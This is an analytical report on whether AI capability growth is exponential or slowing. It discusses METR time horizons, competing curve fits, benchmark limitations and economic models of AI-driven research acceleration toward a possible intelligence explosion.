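| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

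METR changed its tasks along the way, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the speed-up is large. The time horizon doubled about every six and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about every four months until November 2026. If it had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have reached about six and a half hours by November 2026, a quarter of what METR measured.

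### Running out of long tasks

The recent figures are also the least certain. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the results show only that its horizon is long, and the estimate depends on a few of the hardest tasks.

METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate before the new tasks were added and still 2.3 times afterward. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper edge of what the tasks could measure, and METR stopped adding models to that chart after it. The November update uses new tasks that take people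 far longer.

Long tasks take many hours of specialist work to calibrate. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. METR therefore has to use few tasks or estimate the times, and either choice increases the error.

A small set of tasks is also easier to train for. According to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, most tasks between one minute and 16 hours long came from HCAST, a suite whose published documentation describes every task. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, and many of those were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company that trained its models heavily in those two fields, for ordinary commercial reasons, could raise their measured time horizon by more than their general ability had improved.

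### The case that the curve has already bent

The most direct argument against METR's exponential is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. It fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a curve put the inflection point far in the future, but the preprint's fit put it in the past, on 6 June 2025.

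The S-curve appeared to fit very well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes versus 18. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve in three ways.

The score uses errors in minutes rather than percentages. A curve that misses GPT-5's horizon by 10 per cent is off by 14 minutes, which adds 188 to the sum of squares, while one that misses GPT-4's by half is off by 2 minutes and adds only 4. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, whose horizons grew by a similar number of minutes each time. A logistic curve can follow them closely because it is nearly straight around its midpoint.

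Ge and colleagues also chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR chose its line to minimise errors on the log scale, where an estimate of half the measured value counts as the same size of error for any model. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and the comparison includes no later data that could show whether it is fitting noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own.

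Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by this curve. In the spring and summer of 2025, the leading horizon was between o3's 1 hour 32 minutes and the 1 hour 50 minutes of xAI's Grok 4. If that was the halfway point, the ceiling is a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had passed that before the date on the preprint, and Opus 4.6 reached about four times the implied ceiling. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper first among S-curves that people have announced too early, ahead of United Nations birth-rate projections.

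Ge and colleagues' other model is more interesting because it contains a reason for progress to slow. It multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is zero for models without that training. Both depend on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their weights. In the fit to METR's data, the base curve's inflection point is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026. On this account, progress in base models was already slowing, but gains from reasoning hid the slowdown. The error was 204 with two S-curves, 512 with splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces), and 2,875 with two exponentials.

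The two-part model's forecast roughly matches METR's exponential until July 2026, then levels off. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and doubling every seven months gives about four hours for July 2026, but METR had already measured about 16 hours in May. Both forecasts were therefore too low before they diverged, so the comparison supports neither the two-part model nor the seven-month exponential.

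### Multiplying S-curves

Behind the two-part model lies a general claim about technologies whose effects multiply. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, k is the number of curves, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between their midpoints. Before time 0 the product grows exponentially, like e^(kx). After the last midpoint it is always between a quarter and 1. In between, it is roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²), which means that its growth rate is about k − x/α and falls steadily as one curve after another levels off.

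With three curves spaced four units apart, the midpoints are at 4, 8 and 12.

| x | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Curve 3 | Product | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.00034 | 0.0000061 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.00034 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 81,400-fold |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.0088 | 2,900-fold |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 56-fold |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2-fold |

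A curve well below its midpoint grows about 55-fold in four units of time. At the start all three curves are climbing, and their growth factors multiply. By x = 12 only the last curve has room left to grow, and it can at most double. Progress looks fast for most of the period, but the growth factor shrinks at every step. It would stay constant only if a new curve began to climb each time an old one levelled off.

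In METR's data, the doubling time has instead become shorter. A fixed set of logistic curves multiplied together cannot produce that, because on a log scale each curve only bends downwards, and so does their sum. Either a new factor must have been added or the existing curves must have steepened. Ge and colleagues' two-part model can speed up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning begin to multiply the total partway through. Their argument that sustained growth needs new breakthroughs is sound if the multiplicative model is right, but the data up to November 2026 suggest that new contributions have so far arrived faster than old ones faded.

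### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

An S-curve fitted to the data can fail even when the ceiling is near. A logistic curve starts out close to an exponential, then falls below it by a fraction equal to the curve's current height divided by its ceiling. The curve is 10 per cent below the exponential when it reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling, and 50 per cent below at its midpoint.

An S-curve takes about 3.2 of its early doubling times to rise from 10 per cent of its ceiling to the midpoint, where growth is fastest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is less than a year. A year before the midpoint, the S-curve would therefore be less than 10 per cent below the exponential, and no test of AI models comes close to detecting such a gap. Even the improved estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 allowed a true horizon 2.3 times the central figure. An S-curve does not fall that far below its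 exponential until it has passed 56 per cent of its ceiling, which is after the midpoint. Combining results from several models would reveal the bend sooner, although the models are all tested on the same tasks, so their results share some of the same errors.

A time horizon of 27 hours with no visible bend in the curve is compatible with both a ceiling of 270 hours (about seven working weeks) and a ceiling a thousand times higher. These two cases are very different for employers and regulators.

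### Epoch AI's test on later data

A better way to compare curves is to test how well each one predicts the results of models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

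Epoch AI compared eight curves. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that could change slope once. The other five bent upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, predicted every result in the following six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress.

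Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change on the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024, when the pace rose by 90 per cent, and on METR's horizons to October 2024, when it rose by 40 per cent. A 40 per cent rise shortens a doubling time of seven months to five.

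None of the eight curves fitted in the study levels off, so it could not have found an S-curve. A line with a change of slope, or the separate lines for reasoning models, could have shown a recent slowdown, but the best fits showed progress speeding up. The study is therefore good evidence that AI progress on these measures had not begun to slow by early 2026, but it doesn't show where progress will stop.

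WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to the same test, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4's at 24 minutes, six times METR's. Time horizons therefore depend heavily on the kind of task, even when results on both sets of tasks show exponential growth.

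### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Equal steps in time horizons, like equal steps in index points, may not mean equal gains. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's data on 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian assumed only that longer tasks are at least as hard, and their version predicted withheld results better.

Task difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed this entire range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Measured by difficulty, progress in those two years was smaller than the chart suggests, so the later speed-up was probably larger. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

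Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without one, he contends, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. If four successive models have time horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, the gains grow when measured in hours but are equal when measured in doublings. A scale on which the gains shrink would be just as reasonable, and all three scales would rank the models in the same order.

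This is a serious objection to claims about ability in general, but it has less force against forecasts of task length in hours. Forecasters can use a trend in hours to answer a definite question, such as whether an AI model will be able to do a month-long software task by a certain date, without a theory of how much ability such a task requires.

Percentage scores can follow an S-curve even when ability rises steadily, because they have to flatten near their maximum. If a model's chance of answering a typical question correctly is a logistic function of its ability, and its ability rises by the same amount each year, its yearly scores might be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. Scores on real tests often flatten at a lower level. Lee explains that scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that was once the standard benchmark, level off near 93 per cent partly because some of its questions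 are faulty.

Capability can even grow exponentially while a score stays nearly flat. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2025) which shows that small gains in accuracy per step can compound, letting a model finish much longer tasks. If a task fails whenever any step fails, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. Task length therefore rises tenfold, while a chart of accuracy shows a gain of less than one percentage point.

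### Easily checked tasks

METR's tasks all have answers that a program can mark, which is the kind of task that suits reinforcement learning best. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that, unlike in ordinary work, models rarely have to coordinate with anyone or economise on a limited resource, and their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR had already listed these differences itself, and its later tests support part of the criticism. In March 2026 METR reported that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

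METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI's own help with research, but warned that the index it used covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

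In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores would give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap has been widening.

In OpenAI's own data, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's formula holds and each band is represented by its midpoint on a log scale, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because each extends a line through only two points, but the 80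 per cent estimate agrees with Naam's.

On real work, the time horizon grew exponentially at nearly the same rate as on the benchmark when measured at the lower success rate, but it hardly grew at the higher one. Agents became much more likely to finish long jobs but still failed a fair number of short ones, perhaps because researchers give them ambiguous instructions or the tools break. The slower curve matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. The 50 per cent horizon on real work was about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured on its new tasks.

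### How long an unexplained trend lasts

None of these measurements can show when the trend will end. Alexander's fallback is Lindy's law, which gave AI scaling a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years.

The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose a trend has lasted *a* years. It will last at least *t* more only if we are no further than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the way through it. If every point is equally likely, the probability of that is also *a*/(*a* + *t*). Alexander illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign giving the time of its last eruption. An eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago and very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago.

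However, people do not look at trends at random moments. METR's chart became famous because its line was steep, just as newspapers print daily case counts when an epidemic is spreading fastest. An S-curve attracts the most attention near its inflection point, when growth is fastest and about to slow, so the formula would overestimate how long the growth will last.

The answer also depends on the starting date, which Alexander admits people choose somewhat arbitrarily. If the trend began with GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, it has an 18 per cent chance of ending within two years. But he also describes the rule as counting from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's work puts that change in 2024, which makes the present trend about two years old and gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending within two more. The 2024 date seems more consistent with his description of the rule.

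AI progress is not a complete mystery, because forecasters know a good deal about data centres, chip supply and how much money companies can borrow. Alexander uses the rule mainly to argue that people who expect AI to level off soon must explain why. That is reasonable, but anyone who expects the current pace to last a particular number of years must also explain why.

The rule gives the chance that a trend will end, but not whether growth will then slow down or speed up. In March 2025, METR's seven-month doubling trend was six years old, so the formula gave it a 22 per cent chance of ending before November 2026. The trend did end, and progress sped up.

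## Economic models of AI that speeds up its own development

Economists have modelled how much progress a given amount of AI research produces, and what happens once AI systems do the research that improves them. Curves fitted to past results cannot account for that change. The economists' models share a mechanism but use different values for a few parameters, and fairly small differences in those values determine whether the result is runaway growth or a slowdown.

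### Research effort and harder ideas

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant that fixes the units. For AI, A usually means software efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the compute.

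The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, past discoveries make no difference to the growth rate. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves whenever A doubles, so successive doublings might take 12, 24 and 48 months.

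Many fields have avoided that slowdown by hiring more researchers every year. When research effort and technology (A) both grow steadily, A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, or r.

AI changes the picture because the researchers are programs. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so research effort grows in proportion to A. If AI supplies all the labour, A can take the place of I:

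growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the technology improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. If the two are equal, technology grows exponentially without any new chips or staff. Writers on AI call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because only the software improves.

### Two worked cases

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, that factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If λ is 0.8 instead, the factor is 1.15, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer.

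| Doublings completed | Total gain in efficiency | Months elapsed if λ = 1.2 | Months elapsed if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 46 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 70 | 242 |
| 20 | 1,000,000-fold | 87 | 1,211 |

With λ = 0.8, progress never stops, but a millionfold gain takes a century. With λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only about 93 months in total (12 / (1 − 0.8706)).

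Most economists assume that λ is at most 1, since doubling the number of researchers is unlikely to more than double the pace. The ratio λ/β can still be 1.2 if β is small enough. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and the whole series of doublings takes 110 months.

Efficiency cannot become infinite after 93 months, because training a model of a given capability must take some minimum amount of computation. Improvements become harder to find as developers approach that minimum, which the equation represents as a rise in β. Suppose β starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 with every doubling, while λ stays at 1.2. The first five doublings then take 12, 10.4, 9.4, 8.8 and 8.5 months. Later doublings lengthen again, and the tenth takes 12 months. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, efficiency follows an S-curve, and the explosion is its steep middle part. The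 explosion in this example is mild, with a top speed only 40 per cent above the starting pace.

The distance to the ceiling therefore matters as much as r. Davidson and Houlden include it among the main parameters in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, along with r and the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

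These are large amounts of progress, because the three years include the usual growth in compute as well as better software. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, as in the recent past, three years of progress is a 27,000-fold gain, and software alone would have to supply all of it. Ten years of progress would be a gain of roughly 600 trillion-fold. Nobody has measured how far software is from its limits, so the 20 per cent is mostly a judgement about where those limits are.

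### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure r from the history of several fields. The table gives their central estimates and 90 per cent ranges, with the chess range approximated from the standard error.

| Field | Returns to research (r) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
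| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Chess has by far the best data. Volunteers have improved the open-source program Stockfish continually since 2013, testing each proposed change on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They measured the level of technology by the program's rating, converted into the computing time it needs to play equally well. From 255 data points, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If AI supplied the research effort and these values held, each doubling of the technology level would take about 6 per cent longer than the last. The estimated ratio of λ to β is not far enough below 1 to rule out an explosion.

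For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress. In computer vision, for example, the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured effort by counting the authors who published in the field. With so little data, their estimates depend partly on their starting assumptions, which put the median at 1 with a range from 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed that range a lot, but every range except the one for SAT solvers still includes values on both sides of 1.

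The usual shortcut divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, this gives 2.4, three times the careful estimate, because the shortcut is exact only when both have grown steadily for a long time.

Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find, a 2020 study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and others. That study implies an r of about 0.3. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 67 years of data amount to about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect.

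Later estimates of r mostly fall between 1 and 2. Tadepalli (2026) collects several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Davidson and Houlden use 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 and conclude that feedback from AI could overcome diminishing returns.

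The agreement between these figures is less impressive than it seems because they share data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers draw heavily on one set of 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues.

Most of the estimates of r are probably also too high for predicting the effect of adding AI researchers. They count people as the only research input, although researchers in these fields also had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the extra compute, people contributed less than the estimates assume, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than r implies.

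### If experiments need more chips

The compute objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need compute to test new training methods. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might end up waiting for results.

How serious it is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. A restaurant can replace some waiters with tablets, so its elasticity is high. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains nothing from an eleventh driver if each lorry takes one, so its elasticity is zero. Economists often write research effort as

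effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens to effort when labour grows and compute stays the same, if the two have equal weights.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
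| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

If σ is below 1, effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers the company adds. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, and a fixed number of human researchers could already cause one. If σ is above 1, the original condition holds: λ only has to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. In the accelerating case above, a half share for labour would cut the effective λ from 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling would take 32 per cent longer than the last.

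*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies can easily swap one for the other, they should have bought much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

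Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Findings from small experiments may not carry over to large models, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. Those experiments became more expensive relative to salaries because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are needed in fixed proportions, like one driver per lorry.

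The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is reliable. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

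In reply to the objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if the experiments must keep up with the leading models. Better algorithms make those models more powerful at the same rate, so a near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the chips. In either case, AI that was better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would ease the chip bottleneck.

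A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) strengthens the objection. They retrained older models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a roughly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run contributed about 2,700-fold, and changes that help at any scale contributed only 2.6-fold. If compute were fixed, much of the scale-dependent progress might be out of reach. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another explanation: researchers may have looked for methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute each year, and might look for different ones if compute were fixed.

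In practice, companies would not keep their compute fixed, either. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration even where the software loop alone is too weak. But chips take much longer to make than software, so the acceleration would be slower. The condition for this acceleration includes five more elasticities, and researchers have a reasonable estimate of only one of them, the response of AI capabilities to training compute.

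### How much each model has to help with the next

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating λ and β separately. In their model, an acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the returns to research, the increase in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the increase in that index from better algorithms.

They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each appear to have tripled every year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep up the pace, each 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

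The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which would raise research effort by about half over 4.5 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power.

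That conclusion depends on the figure for algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, and research effort still triples, r is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, the same as the estimated gain. If efficiency rises tenfold, the highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to 7 per cent. However, research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold a year since coding agents arrived, which would raise the threshold again. The estimated 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

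An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Abilities useful for AI research could have a similar spurt while most other abilities improved at the old pace.

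### Cheaper models and more capable models

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a mediocre model could replace a good one.

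Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If a model becomes half as expensive to run, a company can run twice as many copies, but people still have to choose promising research directions if none of the copies can. If a more expensive model can also choose directions, AI can do more of the tasks, but the company can run fewer copies to divide among them.

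Research output eventually stalls if AI only becomes more capable or only needs less compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of 2,000 more. However capable the AI becomes, research output cannot exceed the equivalent of 3,000 people unless the AI also needs less compute for the same work. If compute is unlimited but AI can do only half the tasks, output cannot exceed about six times what the human researchers could achieve alone, based on Tadepalli's central figure for how well tasks substitute for one another. Economists call this second limit the Baumol effect, in which the activities that do not speed up come to determine the overall pace.

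An explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to be above 1, and the lower of the two sets the long-run pace:

- efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort
- capability returns = k × s × growth in time horizon / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

The efficiency returns are the usual r, but here efficiency refers to the cost of running models rather than training them. Tadepalli combines four estimates to get an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about a 2.5-fold increase each year. Research effort, measured by the number of staff at leading companies, grows at 0.86 a year. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07, which is barely enough.

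Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses METR's timings of 96 tasks to estimate k, which describes how work is spread across tasks of different lengths. With his central value of 1.31 for k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software (s in the formula) and the rest to compute. Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. He estimates capability returns of 3.45, far above what an explosion requires.

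Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The condition for an explosion is met in about 85 per cent of combinations when only capability is considered, but in 49 per cent when capability and efficiency are considered together. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it gave the lower returns in 80 per cent of combinations. If that is right, policymakers who want to prevent an explosion should watch how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. On his central estimates, lowering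 the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough to prevent one.

The capability figure is uncertain because it comes from METR's easily checked tasks, which may be much easier to automate than deciding what to research. Tadepalli also relies on METR's finding that time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success double at the same rate. On real work at OpenAI, however, the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew in 2026. Using that growth rate, a crude estimate, instead of METR's in the formula lowers the capability returns to about 0.6 and makes capability the bottleneck.

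Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it does not address the compute objection. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could become better than any person at choosing research directions, because it treats such an improvement only as greater efficiency on that task.

### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. The model gives research judgement a central role and uses three stages to turn the ideas above into forecasts with dates.

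In the first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's time horizons to a length guessed to be sufficient, then adjusting the date for slower growth in compute and for the help AI already gives to research. The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, so progress in this model also follows an S-curve.

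Better coding matters less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, a version of the condition that r must be above 1. Otherwise the intelligence explosion ends before reaching superintelligence, which then requires more chips.

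With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43 per cent chance that it would arrive within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and because companies with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute. He also moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

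His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's date for the automation of coding more than its estimate of the speed of an explosion. AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between the two men's forecasts for the later stages to one parameter, how fast AI's research taste improves.

The forecasts have since moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the next update, AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly further and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

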